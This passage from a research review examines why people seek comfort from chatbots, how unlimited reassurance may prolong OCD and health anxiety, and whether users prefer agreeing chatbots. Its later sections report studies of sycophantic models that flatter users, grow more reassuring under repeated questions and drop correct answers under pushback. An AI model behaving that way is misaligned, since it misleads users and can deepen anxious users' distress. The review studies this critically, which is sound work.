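Some of these differences are reasonable because the questions differ slightly in meaning. "Sometimes" has no time limit, and "personal problems" is broader than "feelings". The format probably matters too. People skim long checklists and miss items that apply to them, and they tend to agree with statements they are shown, so the checklist figures are likely to be somewhat low and the agreement figures somewhat high. The checklist is the safer choice for a rough estimate of how many people seek comfort, and its results are also closer to Pew's.

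Memory also introduces errors. Few people could say how many times they have consulted a chatbot this year, let alone how often they wanted comfort. A long conversation on the night of a breakup is easier to remember than forty requests to shorten an email, so people may overestimate how often their use is personal. People also tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were, so some of the 16% who told KFF they had turned to AI for their mental health in the past year may have done so earlier. Some answers are plainly mistakes. Of the 112 young people who had said they sought advice from AI when they felt bad, three then said that they "never" did.

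People may also underreport seeking comfort. Someone who asked about chest pains at two in the morning and went back to sleep reassured may remember it as looking something up. Others may not want to admit to confiding in a machine, especially since so many people think it does more harm than good. The secrecy of the adolescents in Powell's report suggests that some would keep it from a pollster too. It is hard to say whether underreporting or overreporting is larger. Vague memories can't plausibly account for the whole difference between 2% and 20%, but counting people instead of messages can, even if everyone answers accurately.

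### Comfort and learning in the same person

The people in these surveys use AI to learn as well as for comfort. Of Elon's companion users, 82% said AI was very or moderately helpful for learning, and 73% said the same about considering new ideas. In the past six months, 72% had used it for research, more than had used it for any of the seven purposes that qualified them for the survey.

If 82% of people find AI helpful for learning and 51% say it makes them feel better when they are upset, at least 33% must say both. The real overlap is probably much larger, because both answers are more common among people who use chatbots more often. Among people who used chatbots a few times a year, 50% found them helpful for learning and 21% said they helped when they were upset. Among daily users, the figures were 92% and 70%, so heavy users don't seem to be giving up one purpose for the other.

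That is good evidence that comfort and learning are compatible, but weaker evidence that people learn much. "Helping me learn" can mean finding out something that changes one's mind, or collecting new arguments for what one already thought. Someone who had only collected such arguments might still sincerely rate the chatbot as very helpful.

When Rainie and Husser asked the companion users to describe their relationship with AI, 45% called it just a tool, like a search engine or calculator. Only 17% described what the word "companion" brings to mind, something like a friend or confidante. The other 38% said it was mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations. These people would be easy to miss in the records, since most of what they type is probably practical, and easy to overstate in a survey, since they can truthfully say yes to questions about both work and feelings.

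## Why comfort from a chatbot works, and when reassurance prolongs worry

Chatbots can comfort people because they answer at once, cost little or nothing and don't gossip, and because their replies often make people feel understood. But some worries come back however often someone answers them, and a chatbot that answers every time could make those worries last longer. There is decent evidence that chatbots comfort people, but much less evidence that they prolong worry.

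### Availability, cost and fear of judgement

If the woman whose boyfriend cancelled their trip is lying awake at three in the morning, her friends are probably asleep, and she may not have a therapist. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, cite a global median of 13 mental-health workers per 100,000 people. The therapist MacDonald (2026), in *Why young people are turning to AI for support*, points out that many young people in New Zealand have to wait weeks or months to see a person but can get a chatbot's reply immediately.

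Some people may also turn to a chatbot because they can't face telling a person, rather than because they expect warmth from it. *Digital reassurance seeking in OCD* (Karr, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Parsons and colleagues in which people seeking reassurance were more likely to turn to someone they knew when they wanted emotional support, and to go online when they felt ashamed or feared judgement. The study covered the internet in general, but the same reasoning should apply to chatbots. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* similarly argues that socially anxious people may like being able to set the pace of a conversation with something that doesn't judge them directly.

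Others want to spare their friends and family. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), rewording all quotations to protect the writers. One poster thought their friends believed the poster was getting better "since I stopped annoying them", but the poster was sending the same thoughts to ChatGPT. Another asked ChatGPT for help with decisions to avoid repeatedly asking their parents.

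The privacy that makes these disclosures easier is only partial, since the company may store what people type. One member of the forum found it very helpful to confess things to ChatGPT, then panicked when they realized the conversations weren't private. They had already deleted the email address linked to the account and saw no way to remove the conversations.

### Feeling understood

Convenience can't fully explain why chatbots comfort people, since a search engine is just as available and discreet. A chatbot also responds to what each person says. Together, Ibrahim and colleagues' first two experiments show how this can give people more comfort than they were looking for.

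In one comparison, people wanted more emotional and esteem support from someone close to them than from an AI. In another, an agreeing chatbot nevertheless gave people more of both than a neutral one did. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same pattern for certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next. People wanted somewhat more of it from the person than from the AI (d = 0.29), and the agreeing chatbot gave them more of it than the neutral one did (d = 0.39).

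The two chatbots' ratings differed most on esteem support (d = 0.73). If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 77% of people who used the agreeing chatbot rated its esteem support above the neutral chatbot's average.

Some users therefore probably receive comfort they didn't ask for. The woman might ask only whether she can get a refund on the tickets. If the chatbot tells her that her disappointment makes perfect sense, she might come back the next evening for more comfort.

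The two experiments have limits. People who want less sympathy from a chatbot than from a friend may still want some. The second experiment compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the agreeing one was as comforting as a person. The neutral chatbot was also unusually dry, because the team used a second step to remove validating language from its replies. An ordinary chatbot would probably fall between the two.

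### The reassurance cycle

Most people who get a confident answer to a worry feel better and move on. But for people with OCD or health anxiety, asking for reassurance can prolong the worry. People with OCD have unwanted, intrusive thoughts (obsessions) and repeat certain behaviours to relieve the distress (compulsions). Health anxiety is a persistent fear of having or getting a serious illness.

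Suppose the woman can't shake the fear that her boyfriend is about to leave her. The cycle might go like this:

1. He hasn't texted since lunch, and she starts to worry.
2. She asks whether this means he is leaving.
3. The answer is "almost certainly not", and she feels better.
4. An hour later she wonders whether she left out something important, such as how he sounded on the phone.
5. She asks again, with the new detail.

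The relief at step 3 rewards her for asking, so she is more likely to ask the next time she has a doubt. It also stops her from learning that she could have coped without an answer. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain this through exposure and response prevention, the standard psychological treatment for OCD. Patients face what they fear while holding back from the compulsion. When the disaster they expect doesn't happen, they learn a sense of safety that competes with the old fear. Reassurance can end the uncertainty too early for them to learn this. If the boyfriend texts at midnight, the woman may think the answer got her through the evening.

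Reassurance also tends to wear off. In *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, Wang (2026) reviews the clinical literature and notes that people come to need more reassurance for the same short relief. People with health anxiety may go from doctor to doctor for this reason. *Illness anxiety disorder* describes research in which they consulted another doctor because their symptoms had persisted despite earlier reassurance.

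The same information can have opposite effects on different people. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious medical answers from chatbots, cites a 2016 study of people who checked their symptoms online. Those with high health anxiety felt more anxious afterwards, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved. Psychologists use the term cyberchondria for repeated health searching that increases distress and continues despite the harm.

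### Why a chatbot could lengthen the cycle

People eventually stop answering repeated requests for reassurance. In an interview with Hepburn in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude gave the example of someone who keeps asking their partner whether the stove is off. After the third or fourth time, the partner stops answering and the person starts to feel embarrassed. A chatbot keeps answering, and the user has nobody to feel embarrassed in front of.

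Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that remain when a partner refuses to give reassurance. Chatbots leave very little of this friction because they tend to answer quickly and confidently, address the person's particular fear, require little from the user, and provide reassurance as many times as the person asks.

This close fit is probably the biggest difference between a chatbot and a search engine. A chatbot can address how the boyfriend sounded on the phone, which a web page about relationships can't, and the woman can reword her question until the reply covers exactly what is bothering her. One person in Barkhuff's sample said Google also reassured them, but without the specifics they got from ChatGPT.

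The best support for this argument comes from research on families. When relatives answer a patient's repeated questions or help the patient avoid what they fear, symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well. Zaboski and colleagues reason that a chatbot that does the same things should have a similar effect. They add that a person who answered instantly and without limit would do just as much harm, and that a chatbot that hedged more should do less.

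### What clinicians and users report

Some clinicians say they already see this. Aboujaoude told Hepburn about a perfectionist patient who used to spend three to four hours planning each business trip, looking for the best route, time and price. After the patient discovered chatbots, planning took 10 to 12 hours, because there was always another option to compare. In *Whatever Your Chatbot Is Saying, It Isn’t Therapy*, Saini and Bailen (2026), a psychiatrist and a psychologist, describe a similar pattern in people who repeatedly ask about the same symptom, feel briefly calmer and then want to ask again.

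*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a more extreme case, in which a patient at first found a chatbot soothing but then broke down while isolated, sleeping poorly and under heavy stress. The report can't establish what caused the breakdown.

In Barkhuff's sample, 31 of the 100 posts described compulsions that involved AI. One person wrote, "How do I stop using AI for reassurance? I cannot take it anymore!!" Another had felt more anxious since starting to use ChatGPT this way and wondered whether it was to blame. But someone else said AI always got them out of a spiral, and one person reported that ChatGPT had refused to keep reassuring them.

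These accounts show that the problem exists, but they can't show how common it is. Clinics see people whose habits have already become hard to control, and people who ask a chatbot one question and then stop worrying have no reason to post about it. Barkhuff searched specifically for posts that mentioned AI or ChatGPT, so the 31 posts can't be used to estimate how many people with OCD use chatbots this way. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether these people would have worried just as much if they had turned to Google or a patient friend instead.

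### What happens when researchers put the same worry to a model

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems, but so far they have mostly examined chatbots' replies rather than the effects on users. The most relevant, *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 604 invented stories in which someone's behaviour could mean several things. A scripted narrator asked for possible explanations, followed up twice, and then asked for a clearer answer, without adding new facts about the event.

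The team scored each interpretation that concerned the narrator −1 if negative, 0 if neutral and +1 if positive. They multiplied the score by ⅓ if the model presented the interpretation as possible, ⅔ if likely and 1 if nearly certain, then averaged the results. "He probably still cares about you" would score ⅔, or about 67%. The average rose from 3.8% in the first reply to 17.7% in the fourth. When the narrator mentioned symptoms of social anxiety, the average rose from 5.2% to 23.4%.

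The final message asked for a clearer answer, so the models may have been responding only to that request. To check this, Fong and colleagues also sent the request without the earlier exchange. Replies were more certain, supportive and flattering to the narrator when the exchange was included. Repeated questions therefore seem to make models more reassuring even when the evidence hasn't changed. However, even the higher scores were far from full certainty, and the test didn't include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

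For a bachelor's thesis, Wang turned 360 Reddit posts by people seeking reassurance into prompts and sent them to four models, two of them from those families. GPT-5.4 graded all the replies, including its own. It judged that 68% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive certainty, compared with 82% from GPT-5.4, 96% from Gemma and 98% from Qwen. Depending on the model, 19% to 38% of replies pointed out that the user seemed to be seeking reassurance.

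The certainty figures are probably too high. One user was afraid of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and asked for reassurance that thinking about the disease couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 gave that reassurance, and the grader marked the reply as excessively certain, although it was true. Still, on the clinical account, a true answer can keep the cycle going just as a false one can, because the person is asking to get rid of a feeling. It is therefore hard to say what a good reply would be without knowing how often the person has already asked.

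A larger test gives some reason to worry less. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model play users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability and try to draw harmful replies out of nine chatbots, as instructed. Another model rated the chatbots' replies in 810 conversations for concerning behaviour. Scores were lowest for simulated users with OCD and those who mainly sought reassurance, and highest for those with psychosis or mania. Newer models mostly did better than older ones, with the exception of xAI's Grok models.

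However, each conversation lasted at most ten exchanges, and a reply that is harmless once could be harmful if someone gets it every night for a month. Concerning behaviour also increased as conversations went on, though more slowly for OCD than for psychosis or mania. The ratings are rough, since human clinicians who rated the same exchanges agreed only moderately (r = 0.41).

### What happens to people

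The decisive test would be whether anxious people who get reassurance from a chatbot stay anxious longer than those who don't. Zaboski and colleagues report that no study has yet tested whether this reassurance weakens the learning that exposure treatment depends on. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* likewise reports a lack of direct evidence that generative AI causes cyberchondria. Golden and Aboujaoude propose in npj Digital Medicine that repeated chatbot use reinforces avoidance, but they offer this as a framework based on clinical observation and early research.

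The studies that follow people over time address related questions. A study of Chinese adolescents, described in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. This suggests that distress leads to dependence more than the reverse, at least in that group. The finding doesn't rule out the reassurance cycle, because the cycle also starts with an anxious person, and dependence on AI covers much more than repeatedly asking about a fear.

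Trials of chatbots as treatment have mixed results for anxiety, but they don't suggest that chatbots generally make anxious people worse:

- In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a small randomised trial, anxiety fell slightly among people using a therapy chatbot and among those using ChatGPT. Neither change was statistically significant.
- According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), distressed university students had lower anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy.
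- *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled eight studies of anxiety and found no significant improvement. It suggests that this may be partly because only one study in the review used exposure, the kind of therapy that reassurance would be expected to undermine.

A therapy programme is very different from asking ChatGPT the same question every night, and an average can hide a few people who got worse. For now, the idea that chatbots prolong worry is based on a well-supported account of reassurance between people, plausible reasons to think it also applies to chatbots, and a growing number of individual cases.

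### Comfort as a sound reason to use a chatbot

Seeking comfort from a chatbot isn't necessarily a mistake, even if chatbots prolong some people's worries. Karr, who treats OCD, says that everyone needs reassurance now and then, and that it can reduce distress and help people move on. Someone who asks about a rash, learns that it is probably harmless and goes back to sleep has used the chatbot sensibly. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* reports that OCD affects about 1% to 3% of people at some point in their lives. Others have health anxiety, but most people who want comfort are not caught in a cycle of seeking reassurance.

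For many people the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help at all, which is an argument for turning to one for comfort. The argument is weaker for people with OCD. Many of them also don't get timely or adequate care, but unlimited reassurance is most likely to backfire for them. PsyPost's *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms* describes a further risk, that comfort from a chatbot makes people put off seeing a professional who could treat them.

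Claims that users are becoming addicted or attached to chatbots also go further than the evidence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots. In psychology, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Behavioural addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other things, or continuing despite real harm. The reviewers concluded that the studies did not establish either one, although people did form bonds that mattered to them. In one of the studies, 90% of students who used the companion app Replika reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app.

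The review is limited because the reviewers had lost the records of their original search, and they don't present their 12 studies as a complete set. Failing to show attachment also doesn't prove that there is none. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their AI companion's personality. That looks a lot like distress at separation, though this is only one of the four signs of attachment.

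The reassurance cycle doesn't depend on attachment. The woman could think of ChatGPT as a slightly better search engine and still ask it every night whether her boyfriend is leaving.

Zaboski and colleagues suggest telling useful support from harmful reassurance by asking how the person knew when to stop. A woman rehearsing what to say to her boyfriend can stop when she has the words, but if she is asking whether he still loves her, she stops when the answer feels right, and by the next evening it may not. The researchers haven't yet tested how well this works, but one advantage is that it doesn't treat all comfort as a symptom. They also warn therapists against banning chatbots outright, because a patient who can no longer draft an email has a new problem in place of the old one.

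## The view that people want a chatbot that agrees with them

Comfort and agreement often come together, but people can want one without the other. The woman whose boyfriend cancelled their trip might welcome sympathy even from a chatbot that told her he may have had a good excuse. A less charitable view of users is that many would rather have a chatbot that tells them they are right than one that would teach them more.

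Most of the evidence for this view comes from experiments in which people try chatbots instructed to agree, disagree or stay neutral, then rate them or choose between them. People usually prefer the ones that agree. It is less clear that people seek agreement, and making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic doesn't seem to make people like it more.

### What people choose

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and discuss it with three chatbots. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral, and one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. Participants knew the chatbots only as Models A, B and C, tried them in random order, and had three turns with each. They then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

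People chose the agreeing chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order made a clear difference. People who chose the agreeing chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their pick understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that it was the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that theirs gave the most objective advice.

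These reasons make the result harder to interpret. Participants didn't know that one of the models was sycophantic. If the woman picked Model B because it "understood me best", she may have wanted to be understood, and agreeing with someone is one of the easiest ways to seem understanding. The alternatives were also fairly unappealing. The neutral chatbot was as dry as in the earlier studies, and the challenging one had instructions to look for flaws in people's reasoning. Participants couldn't choose a friendly chatbot that disagreed only when it had good reason to. Even so, 45% preferred the neutral or the challenging one.

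People also choose between chatbots before talking to them. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two chatbots for checking political headlines. One drew on left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. In one experiment, 293 American adults chose which of the two to use for eight headlines. The menu listed some of the outlets each chatbot relied on, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but had no labels identifying either as liberal or conservative.

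Most liberals (88.8%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one, but most moderates (75.4%) also chose the left-leaning one. If people had only wanted a chatbot that shared their politics, we would expect moderates to split about evenly and conservatives to choose the right-leaning chatbot about as often as liberals chose the left-leaning one. Many of the moderates, and the third of conservatives who chose the left-leaning chatbot, may have thought that the outlets on its list were more reliable. The same could be true of the liberals. Someone who believes that *The Guardian* is more accurate than Breitbart will choose the left-leaning chatbot even if they only want the truth.

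A chatbot that shares a user's politics also isn't necessarily sycophantic. Each of the two chatbots in the study gave highly consistent verdicts on a given headline, whoever asked, and both were right most of the time. The left-leaning one was slightly more accurate, though participants couldn't have known this when they chose. He and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence from outside the laboratory. This work, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, suggests that Republicans on the social media platform X tend to ask for fact-checks from Grok, a chatbot configured to give conservative answers, rather than from the more neutral Perplexity.

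People were nevertheless willing to believe a chatbot they might not have chosen. In another experiment, He and colleagues had 412 people use both chatbots to check headlines and rate their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after checking it. Trust rose by an average of 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly called a headline true and fell by 0.78 when it correctly called one false. These changes were similar whether or not the chatbot shared the person's politics. The main exception was that people gained less trust in a true headline if both the headline and the chatbot were far from their own politics.

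Participants also believed the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the view, since people who only wanted confirmation could have ignored the chatbot from the other political side. Politics seems to affect people's choice of chatbot more than whether they believe its answers.

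### What people enjoy, and what changes their minds

A chatbot that agrees with a user can supply facts that support the user's opinion, and it can tell the user that the opinion is sensible. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, separated the two in the last of three experiments, which had 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the experiments' designs.

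In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, one with a version told to validate their perspective, and one with a version told to question their beliefs and open them to other views. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, a newer model, and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

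People consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that disagreed, and chose to interact with the agreeing ones. Talking to an agreeing chatbot made people's views more extreme and increased their certainty, while talking to a disagreeing one had the opposite effect. People saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, even though the researchers had given both slanted instructions.

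In the third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, Rathje and colleagues split the agreeing chatbots into those that provided facts and those that only validated the person, and split the disagreeing ones in the same way. Suppose someone says that the government should pay for everyone's healthcare. One agreeing chatbot would list evidence in favour, and the other would tell the person that their position was thoughtful. The researchers found that it was mainly the one-sided facts that made people's views more extreme and certain, and mainly the validation that people enjoyed.

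This suggests that people like agreement more because it shows approval of them than because it supports their opinions. If they had mainly wanted help winning an argument, the facts should have pleased them more. It also means that we can't judge whether a conversation changed someone's views by how much they enjoyed it. The woman might enjoy hearing that her anger is understandable and think no worse of her boyfriend afterwards, while a drier list of five signs of an inconsiderate partner might please her less but do the relationship more harm.

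Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that actively disagreed. This isn't surprising, since few people would look forward to having a stranger question their views on abortion. The standard models also had much less influence than the ones with special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments.

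### How people rate a chatbot that disagrees

A chatbot can disagree without setting out to, by putting accuracy first. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to create four personas:

- The objective persona put accuracy ahead of agreement. It was to remain respectful but hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to reconsider.
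- The baseline persona had no special instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic persona looked for reasons why the user might be right and disagreed very gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy.

Naveed and Fain first ran all four personas through standard tests without human users. One test used 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing the same conflict from opposite sides, and measured how often a persona told both narrators that they weren't in the wrong. In another, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer to a factual question.

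| Persona | Told both sides they weren't in the wrong | Correct answers after pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19% | 82% |
| Baseline | 25% | 60% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 41% | 45% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 63% | 9% |

All four scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test in which nobody pushed back, so the instructions changed how the model responded to people much more than its ability to answer questions.

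Next, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one of the personas: stricter content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective persona lowest for respect, satisfaction and trust. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. Compared with the baseline, it averaged 3.76 against 4.41 for satisfaction and 3.73 against 4.26 for trust. Unlike for respect and satisfaction, Naveed and Fain report a clear difference in trust only between the objective persona and the baseline.

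Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy–approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The people who gave the ratings discussed matters of opinion, such as whether everyone should work four days a week, and never saw the hard-sycophantic persona abandon a correct answer. Their ratings show how they felt when a chatbot questioned their opinions. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the ratings don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The questioning had some effect, since people came away less confident from 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline.

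In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic one. But an automated grader, which had no information about who had used which persona, found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails. On an easy task, then, gentler feedback doesn't seem to have made people's writing much worse.

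Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes another experiment, by Hall and Hart. They asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

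This is some of the best evidence for the view because it involves the users' own problems and a possible downside to agreement. If the woman had taken part, she would probably have been happier with the chatbot that took her side, but might have learned more from one that asked how the week had looked to her boyfriend. But each participant used only one chatbot, so nobody knowingly chose agreement over learning. The evidence of learning is also indirect. People may feel that they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write longer messages because they are defending themselves.

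The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Lee uses this and other evidence to argue that chatbots became agreeable through the accumulated choices of people who want agreement.

### More sycophancy without more approval

In Naveed and Fain's study, neither of the unusually sycophantic chatbot personas got significantly better ratings than the ordinary baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust. If people wanted as much agreement as they could get, they should have preferred the sycophantic personas. With only about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed a small difference, but a much larger experiment had a similar result.

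Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much tax an imaginary person owed, and how to divide money between savings and the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about two-thirds of the decisions, they then chatted for a few minutes with one of two chatbots. One had instructions meant to make it resemble ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions, plus one to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. In the average conversation, 62% of the first chatbot's arguments supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% of the second's.

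After each conversation, people rated how useful and enjoyable it had been and said whether they would want the same chatbot for a later decision. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference could plausibly be due to chance.

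The choice of model mattered more to people than a change in how much the chatbot agreed with them. Some of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and others on the newer GPT-5.2, and people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the newer one again.

Conlon and Schwardmann caution that this doesn't mean people dislike sycophancy. Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as people want them to be. Naveed and Fain's tests fit this explanation. On one set of questions, where a neutral model would match the user's stated view half the time, the baseline persona matched it 72% of the time. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the baseline gave more positive feedback in 95% of the comparisons that had a winner, which left little room for the hard-sycophantic persona to be more flattering in this respect. The hard-sycophantic persona gave more positive feedback in 90%.

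The ratings from these studies would then be consistent with each other. People mark down a chatbot that agrees much less than they are used to, and gain little from one that agrees much more. But Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot that was less sycophantic than usual, so their experiment can't show whether people would have liked one even better.

Their participants also had unusually good reasons to want accurate advice, since many of the tasks paid a bonus for a correct or profitable answer. People were keener to consult the chatbot when a task was complex or had a right answer, and less keen when it raised moral questions. This fits Hart and colleagues' finding that people prefer opposing material when it is useful to them. The woman gets no bonus for judging her boyfriend correctly, so she may care more about how the answer makes her feel.

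### Whether people reward agreement or tone

A chatbot that agrees with people usually sounds friendlier too, so people may like its manner rather than its opinions. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell which, because their instructions to the chatbot changed both. The objective persona scored furthest below the baseline on respect (0.78 points after statistical adjustment, compared with 0.52 on trust). This is weak evidence that manner mattered, because some people find any contradiction disrespectful.

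Ibrahim and colleagues handled this problem better by giving their three chatbots identical instructions on tone and style and varying only how each responded to the user's views. Most people still chose the one that agreed with them. But that chatbot may still have sounded friendlier, since telling someone they are right is itself friendly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted the sycophantic model more, while a friendly style had only a modest effect on how they saw the AI.

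The clearest attempt to separate tone from agreement is by Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. Two of the chatbots adapted to the person's opinion and argued for it, and two kept presenting both sides. One chatbot of each kind praised the user warmly, and the other stayed neutral and professional. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a seven-point scale:

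| | Agreed with the user | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement raised the chatbot's authenticity score by 0.38 points when its tone was neutral, but lowered the score by 0.48 when it gave warm praise. People who found a chatbot less authentic tended to trust it less and to be less interested in using it again, so adding agreement to praise indirectly reduced trust. Sun and Wang suggest that people take a single friendly signal at face value but suspect a motive when several appear together.

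People who talked to a chatbot that agreed with them were less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in what it said. Praise made the chatbot seem more like a social being, which was associated with greater trust. Users seem to reward agreement and tone separately, but the combined benefit isn't simply the sum of the two.

Participants found a warm chatbot that gave both sides about as authentic as a dry one that took the user's side, and these were the two highest scores in the table. One participant liked that the warm chatbot "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". If this holds more generally, the woman might be as satisfied with "That sounds really disappointing, though he may have had a reason" as with "He was wrong to cancel."

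That is a lot to conclude from a small study. The key interaction between praise and agreement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.033). Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the warm chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81. Most people have less pride at stake in a discussion of self-driving cars than in a quarrel with a partner, so the results may not apply to personal disputes.

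### Flattery that people notice

Comments from Sun and Wang's participants help to explain the scores. Agreement seems to please people most when they believe they have earned it. Among those whose chatbot both agreed and praised them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. But a man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone didn't think its programming made it agree. "I think I was making good points", he said.

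Complaints about flattery are also common outside the laboratory. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found ChatGPT's praise irritating and a waste of time. One wrote, in the researchers' rewording, "Just answer the damn question directly."

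Noshin and colleagues found that some users tested whether ChatGPT was simply agreeing with them. Someone working on a startup proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others pretended to be a different person or compared its answers with those of other chatbots. Some wrote instructions to make it less agreeable. These users clearly didn't want unconditional agreement. But the researchers also found users who sought affirming replies, often because they were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness.

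The researchers found these posts by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy. People who enjoy a chatbot's agreement without noticing it have no reason to use such terms, so the posts can't show how many users object. They do show that no single level of agreement suits everyone. An average rating can hide the difference between people who want support and people who want criticism.

### From liking agreement to wanting it

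Most of this evidence shows that people like agreement when they get it, not that they use chatbots to get it. When researchers ask people what they want, people tend to describe something other than agreement. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, people wanted less validation from an AI than from someone close to them.

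People may claim to want the truth because it sounds better, or they may want it and mistake agreement for a sign of it. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the chatbots that agreed with them were the unbiased ones, so someone trying to choose the most honest chatbot could easily have picked the most sycophantic one.

This mistake doesn't require vanity or any wish to be right. Suppose the woman is 80% sure that her boyfriend was wrong to cancel. She asks a chatbot that she thinks is equally likely to be a good judge, right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. A good judge would agree with her 74% of the time:

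0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The first term covers the cases where she and the judge are both right, and the second covers those where both are wrong. A coin toss would agree with her 50% of the time. If the chatbot agrees, the probability that it is a good judge rises from 50% to about 60% (0.74 ÷ 1.24). If it disagrees, the probability falls to about 34% (0.26 ÷ 0.76). So even if she only wanted the truth, she would have good reason to place more trust in a chatbot that agreed with her.

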